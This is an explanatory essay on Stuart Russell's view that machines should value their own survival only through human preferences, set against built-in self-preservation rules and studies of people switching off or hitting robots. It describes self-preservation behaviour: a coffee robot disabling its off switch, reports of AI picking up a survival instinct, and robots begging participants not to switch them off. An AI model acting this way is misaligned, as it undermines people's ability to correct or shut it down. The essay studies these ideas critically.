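# Self-protection derived from human preferences about a machine

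## Why would a machine that places no value on itself avoid damage?

A machine has derived self-protection if it avoids damage only because people would prefer it undamaged, and only as far as they would prefer it. The idea comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who argues that people should build machines whose sole aim is to give people what they want. Suppose a household robot is carrying laundry across the kitchen and comes to a puddle. Water in a leg joint could ruin a motor, so the robot steps around the puddle, because its owners would prefer it undamaged.

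A person in the same kitchen goes around the water mostly to keep their own feet dry. An engineer could build a robot to act similarly by giving its survival some weight in its objective, the measure by which it ranks possible actions. Russell's robot gives its own survival no such weight. It goes around for the sake of the owner, who would have to pay for a new motor, and anybody else who would be worse off if it broke. An observer would see both robots behave the same way until nobody minded whether they broke. Russell's robot would then take the shorter way through the water, while the first would still go around.

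### Three principles and a passage on altruism

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, sets out his design in three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. What people do is the ultimate source of information about what they prefer.

Russell offers his principles as guidance for researchers, not as laws for a machine to obey. He uses "preferences" very broadly. He asks the reader to imagine watching two films, each showing in full detail a future life the reader might lead. The reader prefers whichever life they would choose, and anything that could affect the choice counts. Even a faint dislike of seeing a dented robot in the hallway therefore counts, though much less than health or savings.

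The principles are Russell's replacement for what he calls the standard model, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and it pursues that objective as well as it can. Such a machine may protect itself even if its engineers did not design it to. Russell's stock example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch coffee once someone has switched it off, so a sufficiently capable robot has a reason to disable its off switch. Survival is an instrumental goal, meaning a useful step towards nearly any other goal.

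Russell writes that under the first principle the machine is "purely altruistic," meaning that it attaches no intrinsic value to its own well-being or even its own existence. A thing has intrinsic value for an agent when the agent's objective counts it for its own sake, and derived value when it counts only because of what it brings about or because somebody wants it. Most people value an umbrella in the derived way, and would throw it out if rain stopped for good. Russell's machine values its own body in roughly the same way, except that the benefits go to others.

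He adds that such a machine might still protect itself so that it can go on being useful, because its owner would be unhappy about paying for repairs, or because the sight of a dirty or damaged robot might mildly distress passers-by. He rules out the explanation that it "wants to be alive". He also advises against adding any preference for survival, since that would be an extra incentive not strictly in line with human well-being.

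These reasons involve three kinds of value. Continued usefulness is service value, which is what people would lose because the machine could no longer help them. Survival is an instrumental goal here, just as it is for the coffee robot, with human preferences in place of coffee. The repair bill is property value, the owner's loss in money, and it would remain even if a spare robot could take over the laundry. The passers-by's reaction involves attachment value, which is what people would lose because they care about this particular machine or dislike seeing it harmed. They don't own the robot and it does no work for them, but a machine whose objective includes everyone's preferences has to count their preference not to see it damaged.

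### The argument step by step

Russell makes the point in a couple of sentences. Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

1. The machine takes whichever action it expects to satisfy human preferences best.
2. People would rather have the machine intact than damaged.
3. The machine has some evidence that they would.
4. Therefore the machine has a reason to avoid damage, exactly as strong as it estimates people's preference to be.

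To take some invented figures, suppose the puddle has a one in a hundred chance of ruining the motor. A new motor would cost $200, the household would lose $90 worth of help during the week of repairs, and the family would pay $10 not to see the robot limp about. A breakdown would then cost people $300, so walking through the puddle costs them $3 on average. The robot goes around because that delays the laundry by only a few seconds, which the owner might value at five cents.

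Suppose the replacement has already arrived and the owner plans to scrap the old robot that evening. If the old robot is damaged, nobody will need to buy a new motor or miss its help, and the family's feelings come to perhaps $1. The average loss falls to one cent, so the robot should walk through. It should also walk through with the full $300 at stake if a toddler is about to fall off a chair on the far side.

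The second premise is a claim about people, and it is sometimes false. For example, the owner of a crash-test car wants it wrecked. This is a good reason for Russell's "might", because the three principles alone do not determine whether a machine will protect itself, or how hard it will try. That depends on how much people mind it being damaged, which the machine has to learn from what they do.

On the third premise, Russell thinks that homes are full of usable evidence. People put vases in the middle of the table to keep them from falling and breaking, and a visitor who had never met the owners could infer this from where the vase stands. A robot could draw a similar inference from its own treatment. An owner who dries its feet and keeps its charger away from the sink has shown something about how much she wants it undamaged. The evidence will never be complete, though. *Повністю узгодити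 ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо*, published by the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA in October 2026, quotes Russell as saying that machines that know exactly what people want are an unattainable goal. A robot built on his principles therefore acts on an estimate of how much people value it, which can be too high or too low.

An engineer could give the robot's survival the right weight directly, instead of deriving it from people's preferences. Russell discusses a similar choice about animals in a note to *Human Compatible*. He writes that if the machine's objective includes terms for animals, with weights that match how much people care about them, the result is the same as if the machine cared about animals only through people. Likewise, a robot with a built-in weight of $300 on its own survival would take the same step around the puddle. But by the evening of the scrapping, the loss to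 people has fallen to $1, while a weight fixed at the factory would still be $300. Russell says that machines built on his principles will adapt if people come to care more about animals. A derived value for the robot's own survival would also rise or fall as people's preferences changed.

### The assistance game

The assistance game is a mathematical version of the three principles, developed by Russell and his colleagues. A person and a machine share one objective, but only the person knows it, so the machine must learn it from what the person does. In one example from *Human Compatible*, a human named Harriet and a robot named Robbie make paperclips and staples. Harriet values a paperclip at 45 cents and a staple at 55 cents, while Robbie knows only that the two values add up to a dollar. Harriet first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie then makes 90 paperclips, 90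 staples or 50 of each.

On her own, Harriet would make two staples, worth $1.10. With Robbie watching, that choice would lead him to make 90 staples, worth $49.50 to her. If she makes one paperclip and one staple instead, she gives up ten cents, but Robbie takes it as a sign that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth $50. In the solution to the game, making one of each is her best move whenever she values paperclips between 44.6 and 55.4 cents. Robbie never learns the exact figure, but he learns enough to do as well for her as if he knew it.

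All the payoffs in this game are Harriet's. Damage to Robbie matters only if it changes what Harriet gets, and Robbie has to learn how much it matters from her behavior. Russell's later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* compares this arrangement with employment. An employer has to offer incentives because the employee has interests of their own, whereas the robot has none. For example, an employee sent into floodwater will want boots regardless of what the boss thinks of the expense, while a robot in an assistance game considers only what people would lose if it waded in.

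The basic model assumes that Harriet is rational and knows what she wants. Russell compares this to an engineer's assumption that a beam is perfectly rigid, but says it is probably much worse because people are far from rational. This is a weakness in the account of self-protection, since an owner may not know how much she would mind losing a robot until she has lost one.

### From "no innate desire" to an obligation

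Russell has described the machine's attitude to its own survival in several ways, and the descriptions are not fully consistent. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), he wrote that the machine should have "no innate desire to protect itself". The coffee robot also fits this description because, as Russell explains earlier in the article, a fixed-goal machine's wish to survive follows from its goal and is not innate. His machine differs from the coffee robot in the rest of its design, namely the human objective and the uncertainty about it.

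In his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) said that the robot "has no interest in preserving its existence whatsoever". He was contrasting it with Isaac Asimov's fictional Third Law of Robotics, which tells a robot to protect its own existence. Russell probably did not mean to rule out a robot that steps around a puddle to save its owner a repair bill, though his sentence does so if taken literally. After the talk, he rejected a rule that a machine must always comply when a human tries to switch it off, and gave the example of a self-driving car with a five-year-old on board. That car has a reason to keep running, which is to keep the child safe.

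Unlike the talk, the 2019 passage limits the denial to intrinsic value and lists the reasons for self-protection that remain. Russell put more emphasis on self-protection in a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*. He called staying in working order an "obligation" that the first principle already covers, since a machine has to work to help people. He said this made Asimov's law "strictly unnecessary".

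The gap between "might" in 2019 and "obligation" in 2020 is smaller for a machine of this type than it would be for a person. A person can be free to do something without having to do it, but a machine that always takes the best available action stays in working order only when that is best for people, and then it must. "Might" allows for the facts to vary, and "obligation" applies where they favour a working machine. The interview does narrow the grounds, because Russell speaks there of the machine's benefit to humans and its ability to help them, and leaves out the repair bill and the passers-by. The statements are compatible as long as "desire" and "interest" mean intrinsic value, though the TED sentence claims too much on its own.

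### Strength, limits and stability

Even if the argument is correct, it does not settle how a particular robot will behave, including how much human benefit it will give up to avoid damage. That amount depends on prices, how soon a replacement can arrive and people's feelings, so it will differ between a laundry robot in a city flat and the only surgical robot in a remote hospital.

By the argument above, a robot that has correctly understood everyone's wishes has no grounds to resist if its owner wants to switch it off, sell it for parts or send it into a burning house to rescue the dog. Russell's off-switch game formally tests part of this claim. The robot might still take great care of itself the rest of the time.

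Stability concerns what happens over time, when wishes change or when the machine has learned its caution in a way Russell does not intend. In *Human Compatible* he notes that a robot watching his morning routine should learn that he wants coffee, but should not come to want coffee itself. Likewise, a machine that watches people dodge traffic should learn that people want to live, without coming to want that for itself. Russell was fairly relaxed about this in 2019, writing that machines which study human motives need not share them, any more than criminologists become criminals. By November 2026 he was warning that machines had begun to copy them. Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026) reports him as saying that this instinct would give AI systems a reason to act pre-emptively against people if they faced a general threat. His third principle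 also relies on human behaviour, but as evidence about people. A machine that imitates the behaviour instead can learn to protect itself without basing this on any owner's preference.

The result would be functional self-interest, meaning self-protection that no longer depends on what people want from the machine, whether or not the machine feels anything. The puddle case gives a rough test for it. Suppose the owner makes clear that she no longer minds if the old robot breaks and that she would like the laundry sooner. If the robot goes around the puddle once or twice more, it may only be slow to update its estimate of what she wants. If it has clear evidence of her wishes and still goes around every time, it is no longer avoiding the puddle for her sake.

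## Would a built-in rule of self-protection work better?

A robot that still goes around the puddle after its owner has stopped caring may have learned the habit by copying people, or an engineer may have built it in. Built-in self-protection is a rule, or a term in the objective, that favours the machine's survival whatever people want at the time. It is easy to write down and to test in a factory, and it works from the first day, before the robot has learned anything about its owner. Russell would leave it out, so he needs to show that it does some harm, not just that it is unnecessary.

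### Asimov's Third Law

The best-known rule of this kind is the last of the three laws built into the brains of the robots in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950). The First Law forbids a robot to injure a person or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. The Second Law requires it to obey people's orders unless they conflict with the First Law. The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two.

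Asimov based the Third Law on the robot's value to people, not on concern for the robot. In a recording played in *The Laws Of Robotics*, a podcast episode (Bartneck, 2021), he explains that a robot must protect itself because it is "an expensive piece of equipment", which is an appeal to property value. He adds that it must "cheerfully" destroy itself if an order or a human life requires it. In a magazine column, COMPUTE!'s *Isaac Asimov And The Three Laws* (1981), he gave a different reason, service value, and wrote that the laws apply to every tool people use. A knife has a handle so that nobody cuts their fingers, and a sharp edge so that it cuts. Its maker chooses a tough material because a knife that snapped or went dull would be useless, but the toughness must not make it less safe or less effective.

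Asimov and Russell agree about why a machine should remain intact, but differ over whether the machine needs to be given the reason. A knife doesn't need it, because it makes no choices and its maker can decide in advance how tough it should be. A robot that picks its own route will encounter situations its maker didn't foresee, and if it has only the rule, it can't check whether the reason for the rule still holds.

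### Speedy at the selenium pool

Asimov explored this problem in "Runaround", a 1942 story later included in *I, Robot*. Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, are reopening a mining station on Mercury. The photocell banks that shield them from the sun are failing, and they need selenium for the repair. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to a selenium pool seventeen miles away, treating the errand as routine and giving the order without urgency. When Speedy fails to return, Donovan tracks it by radio and finds that it has circled the pool four times in two hours.

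Powell works out why. In these robots the laws act like forces of varying strength. Speedy is "as expensive as a battleship", so its makers gave it a stronger Third Law than usual. Donovan's casual order produced only a weak pull from the Second Law. Carbon monoxide seeping out near the pool would corrode Speedy's iron body, and the danger grows as the robot gets closer. Speedy circles at the distance where the push away from danger equals the pull of the order.

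Suppose the danger pushes Speedy back with a strength of 100 at the pool, and 20 less for each mile away from it, while the order pulls it forward with a strength of 60. Speedy walks in until it is two miles away, where the push is also 60, and gets no further. If the Third Law were half as strong, the push would never exceed 50 and Speedy would reach the selenium. It would also get there if Donovan's order had a strength of 120.

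Donovan first suggests increasing the danger, so the engineers have jars of oxalic acid thrown behind Speedy, where the heat turns the acid partly into carbon monoxide. Speedy moves off, but drifts back once the gas clears. In the invented numbers, raising the push by 20 everywhere would only move the balance point from two miles to three. Powell then walks out into the sunlight, too far to get back by himself. The First Law overrides the other two, and Speedy carries him into the shade. Donovan sends Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium "at all cost", and Speedy returns in 42 minutes.

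Speedy's makers set the strength of its Third Law according to what the robot cost to build. They could not have known that two lives would one day depend on the robot walking into danger, and nobody at the station could lower the setting. The stronger law did not even protect Speedy well. It kept the robot away from the pool without sending it home, and by the time the engineers returned with the acid, Speedy was limping.

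The fixed weight on self-protection only partly explains why Speedy got stuck. Donovan never told Speedy that anyone would die without the selenium. A robot of Russell's type, given the same offhand order, could reasonably have guessed that a kilogram of selenium was not worth risking a robot as expensive as a battleship, so it might have turned back too. But it would have had no reason to keep circling, since that would corrode it without bringing anyone selenium. It would have done better to go back and ask how badly the engineers needed the selenium. Once they explained, its estimate of what people wanted would have changed, and it would have gone in. The story's plot needs a stuck robot, so it illustrates the weakness of a fixed weight without proving that real machines would behave this way.

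Some roboticists have changed the ranking of the laws. *AutoRT* (2024) describes a system for directing large numbers of robots with AI models. It puts self-protection above obedience, on the grounds that the robots currently need protection from people who ask them to do tasks that could endanger them. It also shortens the First Law to a ban on injuring people, dropping the part about harm through inaction, because the robots can do so little.

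A robot that followed both changes literally would have let Powell die. A robot that stays in the shade while a man dies in the sun has not injured him, so the rule to protect itself still applies and outranks his orders. This hardly matters for the robots in question, which have only one arm and are instructed to lift nothing heavier than a book and to avoid tasks involving people. It would matter if somebody copied the rules into a robot strong enough to carry a person. Asimov's own wording is also still in use. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) lists his laws, including the Third, among its handwritten sets of rules for robots.

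### The case for building it in

In *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, Robert Fisher, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, argues that a machine needs some mechanism for self-preservation, though not a fear of death. Without such a mechanism, he writes, the machine would have no reflexes, so it would suffer collisions, burns and electrical faults. Reckless or malicious people could easily damage it, and it would not go for repairs. He considers this a waste of economic and intellectual resources.

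Most of this list would also give Russell's robot a reason to protect itself. It would go for repairs because its owner is worse off with a broken robot, and it would count wasted money as a loss to whoever paid. Fisher makes a good argument against a machine with no self-protection, but gives little reason to prefer a built-in rule. Reflexes are the exception, because a falling robot has no time to estimate what its owner would like.

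Murphy and Woods (2009) observe in *Beyond Asimov* that even the inexpensive Roomba vacuum cleaner detected stairs, while many expensive commercial robots could not fully protect their owners' investment. In an extreme case, the designers of bomb-disposal robots left all safety decisions to a remote operator, who worked with a time delay and a poor interface and was often tired or under stress. Murphy and Woods compare this to an astronaut who has to ask mission control for permission to duck.

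Engineers had known since the 1960s how to do better with guarded motion, in which a person drives the robot but its software blocks dangerous moves, such as driving into an obstacle, unless the person explicitly orders them. By the late 1980s they had developed this into something like reflexes. Murphy and Woods think cost was perhaps the main reason it had not spread further. Guarded motion needs extra sensors, and customers tend to be "wildly overconfident" that nothing unusual will happen.

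This is a problem for derived self-protection too. A robot that learns from its owner's behaviour could take her refusal to pay for a sensor as evidence that she doesn't much mind losing the robot, when she has underestimated the risk. Russell says that a machine has to allow for people's irrationality when it interprets their choices, but a new robot has little information about how its owner misjudges things. Designers who have seen hundreds of robots fall down stairs know more, and it would be foolish not to give the robot that knowledge.

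Murphy and Woods's proposed version of the Third Law would give a robot enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as this allows a smooth transfer of control to people or other machines and is consistent with their other two laws. Those laws require people to deploy robots only to the highest legal and professional standards, and require robots to respond to people as their roles demand. *Science Fiction's Robotics Laws Need Reality Check*, a Space.com article about the proposal, gives the example of a Mars rover, which should know not to drive off a cliff unless its operators specifically tell it to.

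However, control does not always pass to the human. Murphy and Woods note that when there is very little time to react, a pilot may not be allowed to override some commands from software that keeps a plane within safe limits. They want designers to identify such situations in advance, including those where the machine is better informed than the person. Their law covers how a robot stops protecting itself and hands over control in much more detail than Asimov's, but it still does not specify how much self-protection is worthwhile.

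### Fisher's weighted costs

Fisher does offer a way to calculate this. He would have a machine judge each possible decision by its total cost:

κ₁φ₁ + κ₂φ₂ + κ₃φ₃

φ₁ is the cost of any change in people's health, summed over everyone affected. φ₂ is the cost of any change in their well-being, including material well-being. φ₃ is the cost of any change in the health of the machine's own mind. The three κs are weights, which Fisher leaves open.

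Fisher says that a machine's body is "only of modest value" and gives it no term of its own. A broken arm therefore counts only through φ₂, as a loss to the robot's owner, which is very close to Russell's approach. Fisher gives the mind a separate term because he considers it highly valuable. But if it is valuable because people spent a great deal developing it, its loss is a material loss to those people, which φ₂ already includes, so the separate term would count it twice. Backups make the term even harder to justify by development cost, since, as Fisher points out, a machine can sacrifice its body when its mind is stored elsewhere.

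The term φ₃ can also be read as the value the mind has for its own sake. Fisher says he does not know whether it would be right to turn off a true AI, and anyone who thinks such a mind could matter morally has a reason to include the term in the formula. Double counting is then no objection, because φ₃ stands for a loss to the machine and not to people. Russell told 80,000 Hours that if machines really had subjective experience, it would affect the calculation and might mean that people could not go ahead with the enterprise. His argument against a separate term is strongest for machines that have no experiences.

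Another difference is that Russell's principles require the machine to pick the best action, while Fisher's formula allows any action that leaves things no worse. (Fisher writes that the action should "not decrease" the total cost, but he evidently means "not increase".) Fisher wants to leave the machine free to pursue its own agenda when the consequences are neutral, and to avoid a society of suffocating "helpers".

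Fisher's rule can therefore protect a robot less than Russell's does. In the earlier example, walking through the puddle cost people $3 on average and going around cost five cents. If the household values having its laundry delivered at $5, either route leaves people better off than if the robot had stayed where it was. Fisher's rule allows both routes, while Russell's requires the robot to go around.

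Researchers at the Bristol Robotics Lab have run a simpler weighted sum on real robots. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes their software, which simulates the robot's options and scores each one on measures such as how close any person would come to danger, how close the robot would come to danger, and how close the robot would get to its goal. The robot takes the option with the highest total. The danger to the robot counts directly in that total, whether or not anyone would lose anything if it broke.

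### Counting the same loss twice

Russell argues in *Human Compatible* that any preference for survival adds an incentive out of line with human well-being. This objection applies to all these designs. He doesn't give a numerical example, but one is easy to construct.

Suppose that damage to a robot would cost people 2,050 euros, counting every kind of loss, and that its usual route carries a 2% chance of damage. Avoiding that risk is worth 41 euros to them. A detour would avoid it, but the delay would cost them 60 euros, so they would prefer the robot to take its usual route. Now suppose an engineer adds a bonus for survival worth 1,000 euros. The robot then acts as if 3,050 euros were at stake, which makes avoiding the risk worth 61 euros in its calculation. It takes the detour, leaving people 19 euros worse off on average.

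The robot is right about what people want and counts their full loss, but it then adds 1,000 euros that nobody would lose.

The harm this does depends on the size of the bonus. With a bonus of 10 euros, the robot would pay at most 41.20 euros to avoid the risk, and few owners would notice. But the bonus stays the same when people's losses shrink. If people no longer mind losing the robot at all, a robot with the 1,000-euro bonus will still impose costs of up to 1,000 euros on them to escape certain destruction.

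If owners underestimate their losses, an engineer could correct for this better by giving the robot a higher starting estimate than by adding a bonus. Suppose the robot has learned from an overconfident owner that damage would cost only 1,050 euros, when the right figure is 2,050. Adding 1,000 would fix the error. But a higher starting estimate could fix it too, and would settle near 2,050 as the robot learned more. The bonus would still be added after the robot had learned the right figure, and would then do harm.

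### A weight that matches

The double counting happens because the bonus is added to a loss that the robot already counts. An engineer could instead replace people's losses in the calculation with a single term for the robot's survival. Russell's note on animals suggests that this would do no harm as long as the term matched people's losses exactly, though applying the note to a machine's own survival adapts his argument.

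With a built-in term of 2,050 euros and nothing else for damage, the robot values avoiding the 2% risk at 41 euros and declines the 60-euro detour, as it would with derived self-protection. Russell's objection to "any" preference for self-preservation is therefore too broad if it covers such a term. But the equivalence depends on the built-in value matching the derived one. The same note in *Human Compatible* warns that giving every living animal equal weight would be catastrophic, since Antarctic krill alone outnumber people fifty thousand to one.

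The two designs behave differently when people's wishes change, as with the old robot on the evening of its scrapping. If damage would now cost people only 100 euros, the robot with the built-in term will still take a 30-euro detour, although avoiding the risk is worth only 2 euros to them. The built-in term can also make the robot protect itself too little. If the family comes to rely on it to look after a sick relative, the loss might rise to 10,050 euros, and the robot would still refuse to spend 60 euros to avoid the risk, although avoiding it would be worth 201 euros to them.

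The two approaches can lead to different behavior even before anything changes, if the robot is unsure what people want. Suppose damage is equally likely to cost the owner 100 euros or 4,000 euros, an average of 2,050. A robot that uses the average takes the risky route, at an expected cost of 41 euros. A robot that asks first can take the risk if the answer is 100, which costs 2 euros on average, and the detour if the answer is 4,000, which costs 60. Its average cost is 31 euros, so asking is worthwhile if it takes up less than 10 euros' worth of the owner's time. A robot with a fixed term of 2,050 has no reason to ask, because its objective already sets the cost of damage.

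An engineer could keep updating the built-in self-protection term by hand to follow people's wishes, but the robot will be wrong between updates. If the robot instead updates the term itself by learning what people would lose without it, its self-protection is again derived from their preferences, and the term only stores the latest estimate.

### Reflexes as a means

Given these objections, Fisher's case holds only for reflexes. Suppose a robot slips at the top of a staircase and has a fifth of a second to grab the rail, but needs a full second to work out what its owner would lose if it fell. Its designers can do that calculation beforehand. Grabbing the rail costs almost nothing and a fall could cost people 2,050 euros, so they build in the grab. This works even if the robot does not value its survival.

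A built-in reflex continues to serve people's wishes only if they can change it when those wishes change. Guarded motion, as Murphy and Woods describe it, meets this condition because an explicit order overrides it. The owner of a crash-test car could give that order to make the car crash. A habit the robot has learned for itself may be harder to switch off than one its designers built in and documented.

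The aircraft software is a harder case because it may refuse a command as soon as the pilot gives it. The justification is that people are on board, and a mistaken command could kill them before anyone could correct it. That reasoning doesn't extend to an empty delivery robot with nobody nearby. If its owner knowingly orders it down the stairs, a reflex she cannot override puts the robot's safety ahead of what she wants.

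## What do people value in a machine's survival?

When a delivery robot falls down a flight of stairs, the company that owns it pays for repairs, and a customer waits longer for dinner. A child who waves to the robot every morning may miss it. These are losses of property value, service value and attachment value. The losses often fall on different people, and a new robot makes up for some of them much better than for others.

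### Money and help

The property value at stake is the cost of repairing or replacing the machine, whichever is lower. If a robot needs a $200 motor but could be replaced for $150, the loss is $150. Insurance shifts the loss to the insurer but doesn't remove it, so a machine that counts everyone's preferences has much the same reason to protect itself whether or not it is insured.

The people who lose service value often don't own the machine. When a hospital's robot for carrying medicines between wards breaks down, for example, patients have to wait. A replacement restores this value once it has arrived and can do the job equally well. That may take a while if the old robot had learned things on the job, as a laundry robot might learn which shirts shrink. With a copy of the old robot's memory, the new one wouldn't have to relearn them.

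A machine could easily count these losses twice. Suppose a family can buy an equally good robot for $600, but goes without $90 worth of help during the week it takes to arrive. Losing the old robot costs them $690. Adding the value of the laundry it would have done in later years would be double counting, because the $600 already pays for a robot that will do that laundry. But if the maker has stopped selling the model and nothing else does the job, the family keeps its $600 and loses the later years of help, which can be worth far more than the robot's price.

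### Valuing a machine for its own sake

Attachment value is harder to classify, because people can be attached to a machine they neither own nor use. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard offers a way to describe it in "Two Distinctions in Goodness" (1983), which separates two questions that philosophers had tended to treat as one. The first is whether people value a thing as an end or only as a means. The second is whether its value comes from the thing itself or from something outside it.

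A thing can be valuable as an end even though its value comes from something outside it. One of Korsgaard's examples is a beautifully enamelled frying pan. A cook may want it partly for its own sake, not just to fry eggs, but would hardly want it if frying pans had no place in people's lives. Similarly, a family may like having an old robot around for more than the work it does, but its value to them still depends on the part it plays in their life.

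In Russell's design, the robot's objective gives its survival only the value derived from human preferences, even though the family values the robot for its own sake.

The philosophers Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen added in "A Distinction in Value: Intrinsic and For Its Own Sake" (2000) that people can value an object for its own sake because of its history. For example, someone may value a dress this way because Princess Diana owned it, although her ownership is a fact about the dress's past and not about its cloth or cut. A critic could reply that this person really values a state of affairs, namely that Diana's dress still exists. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that people want the dress to go on existing because they value the dress.

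### Would an identical copy do?

A tailor could make a dress indistinguishable from Diana's and just as good to wear, but it would not be the dress she owned. Likewise, suppose a truck crushes the family's robot and the maker delivers an identical one the next morning, with the same memories and scratches. The copy restores almost all of the service value, because it does the laundry as before.

Whether the copy restores the attachment value depends on what each person was attached to. If the grandfather rebuilt the old robot's leg in his last summer, the copy has a leg that he never touched. A daughter who liked the way the robot joked with her may be quite happy with a copy that makes the same jokes and remembers hers, or she may feel that her friend died under a truck. Even a secret swap could count as a loss under Russell's broad definition of preferences, because a person watching a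 film of that future might see the maker carry in the new robot.

People disagree about whether a copy of a machine can replace the original. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarises a study by the communication researcher Jaime Banks of users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down in 2023. Some users tried to recreate their companion on another service, while others grieved for it as irrevocably dead. To know whether a backup would console its owner, a machine therefore has to learn about that particular owner.

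### Switching robots off

Most experiments on the subject use a robot that the participants have known for about ten minutes. They don't own it and will never need it again. If they are reluctant to harm it, this is probably because they dislike the harm, not because they share a history with the robot.

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), people played Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a desktop robot with a cat's face. They had read that switching it off would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter told them to turn the dial that switched it off, the robot begged to stay on, and its speech slowed as the dial moved. All 38 people in the analysis switched it off. They took 34.5 seconds on average if the robot had been clever and agreeable, and 11.8 seconds if it had been neither. The groups had only eight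 to eleven people each, and the researchers ask readers to treat the results with great care.

In Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots*, Bartneck says that people hesitate especially when the robot would lose its memory or personality. That is plausible, but this experiment can't confirm it because every participant got the same warning about the robot's memory.

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people, nearly all students, planned a week and played a question game with Nao, a small humanoid robot. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot cried out to 43 of them not to do it, and said it was scared it would not brighten up again. Thirteen of those 43 people left the robot on, compared with one of the other 42.

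Whether the robot had chatted about pizza and its birthday or kept strictly to the task made no significant difference to people's decision. Nearly everyone switched off a robot that didn't object, which suggests that ten minutes of pleasant company creates little attachment by itself. Most of the effect came from the robot's plea, which a machine could learn to use. Of the thirteen people who left the robot on, some felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will, while others were curious about what it would do next or afraid of doing something wrong.

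Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, nearly replicated this result under stricter conditions. They told 106 students in advance to switch a Nao robot off at the end of a task. When the time came, the robot asked them not to, saying it was afraid of the dark, and 35 of them (33%) left it on, compared with 30% for Horstmann's begging robot.

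In both studies, about a third of people spared a robot that pleaded. Everybody in the iCat study obeyed the order to switch the robot off, but the order alone cannot explain this, since Őrsi's students had an order too. The robots, pleas and settings all differed, and nobody has yet worked out which difference mattered.

### Hitting robots

Hitting a robot can cost somebody money, which makes it harder to tell whether people who hold back are attached to the robot or concerned about property. In *To kill a mockingbird robot*, Bartneck, Mubin and Al Mahmud asked people to destroy a small robot and ran into several practical and methodological problems. Horstmann and colleagues report that all the participants obeyed and hit the robot with a hammer, and that most giggled or laughed while doing it. The laughter may have been a release of tension.

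Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, asked 101 people to strike a Hexbug Nano, an inexpensive toy insect, with a mallet. Some first read a short story about the toy as "Frank", who was friendly, liked to play and had red as his favourite colour. Others read a story about the toy's months in the laboratory, which gave it no name or personality, and the rest read nothing. People hesitated for an average of 5.4 seconds after Frank's story, 6.1 seconds after the other story and 3.5 seconds without one.

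It seems that an object's history can matter to people even when that history is a few invented sentences, although the effect was clear only when the toy stood still. People who scored high on empathic concern, a tendency to feel compassion for others, also waited longer (6.4 seconds compared with 3.6). Darling and colleagues take this as a sign that empathy was involved, not just the toy's perceived value. That reading is fair, but a delay of a few seconds is weak evidence of how much anyone would give up to spare a robot.

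Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, asked people why they hesitated to hit a robot. Their 65 participants in Glasgow spent about ten minutes with Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall. The experimenter then handed each of them a metal mallet and told them to hit the robot hard on the head once. Only three refused, and the experimenter stopped the others once they stood up to do it.

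In the interviews, 30 people mentioned a dislike of destroying property in general, 25 the cost of the robot, and 16 a feeling of connection with it. One participant felt the same dislike about smashing a toaster that engineers had worked hard to perfect, which shows that people can dislike seeing a machine harmed without being fond of it. Buying a new toaster would not remove that dislike. Other participants had been thinking about the weight of the mallet or trying to understand the task. The time people took before striking therefore reflects a mix of property value, attachment and confusion.

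Even an industrial machine can produce such reactions. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, had 40 students sort screws beside a robotic arm for about two minutes and then switch it off. When all its motors cut out at once, 17 of 20 students described the movement in negative terms such as "dead" or "lifeless". When the arm first folded itself up slowly, only three of 20 described it negatively, and most thought it was going to sleep or returning to its place. The arm had nodded and leaned towards the screws as if it were interested, so it was not behaving quite like an ordinary tool. Still, the result suggests that people's distress depends partly on how a machine stops.

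### Jibo and GPT-4o

Owners can form much stronger attachments at home. Jibo, a talking tabletop robot with a swivelling head, went on sale in 2017 for about $900. Cynthia Breazeal, one of the researchers in the toy insect study, had founded the company that made it. The business failed, and in 2019 the robots told their owners that the servers Jibo relied on would soon shut down.

These robots were undamaged and still on their owners' kitchen counters, but they were losing most of what they could do, and with it the personality their owners had got used to. Oberlender and Erel describe a 2020 study in which Elizabeth Carter and colleagues examined Twitter posts about the end of several robots, including Jibo. People often used similar language to mourn robots and humans, and many addressed the robot as "you". Posting a tweet takes little effort, so the posts are evidence that people cared,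 but not of how much. Robot funerals are a slightly better sign of how much people care, and Oberlender and Erel note that some companies now offer them to owners whose robots are beyond repair.

GPT-4o was a language model with no body. OpenAI released it in May 2024 and used it as the default in ChatGPT for more than a year. OpenAI removed it in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5, brought it back within days after protests, and retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Users lost its help and companionship, but hardly any property value, because they owned no part of the model.

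Lai studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from the first nine days of the protest against GPT-4o's removal. In about 13% of them, users said they depended on the model for work or other tasks, and in about 27%, users described an emotional bond with it. One user ran a creative business with GPT-4o as a "partner" and called its sudden removal a huge blow. Another had named the model Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

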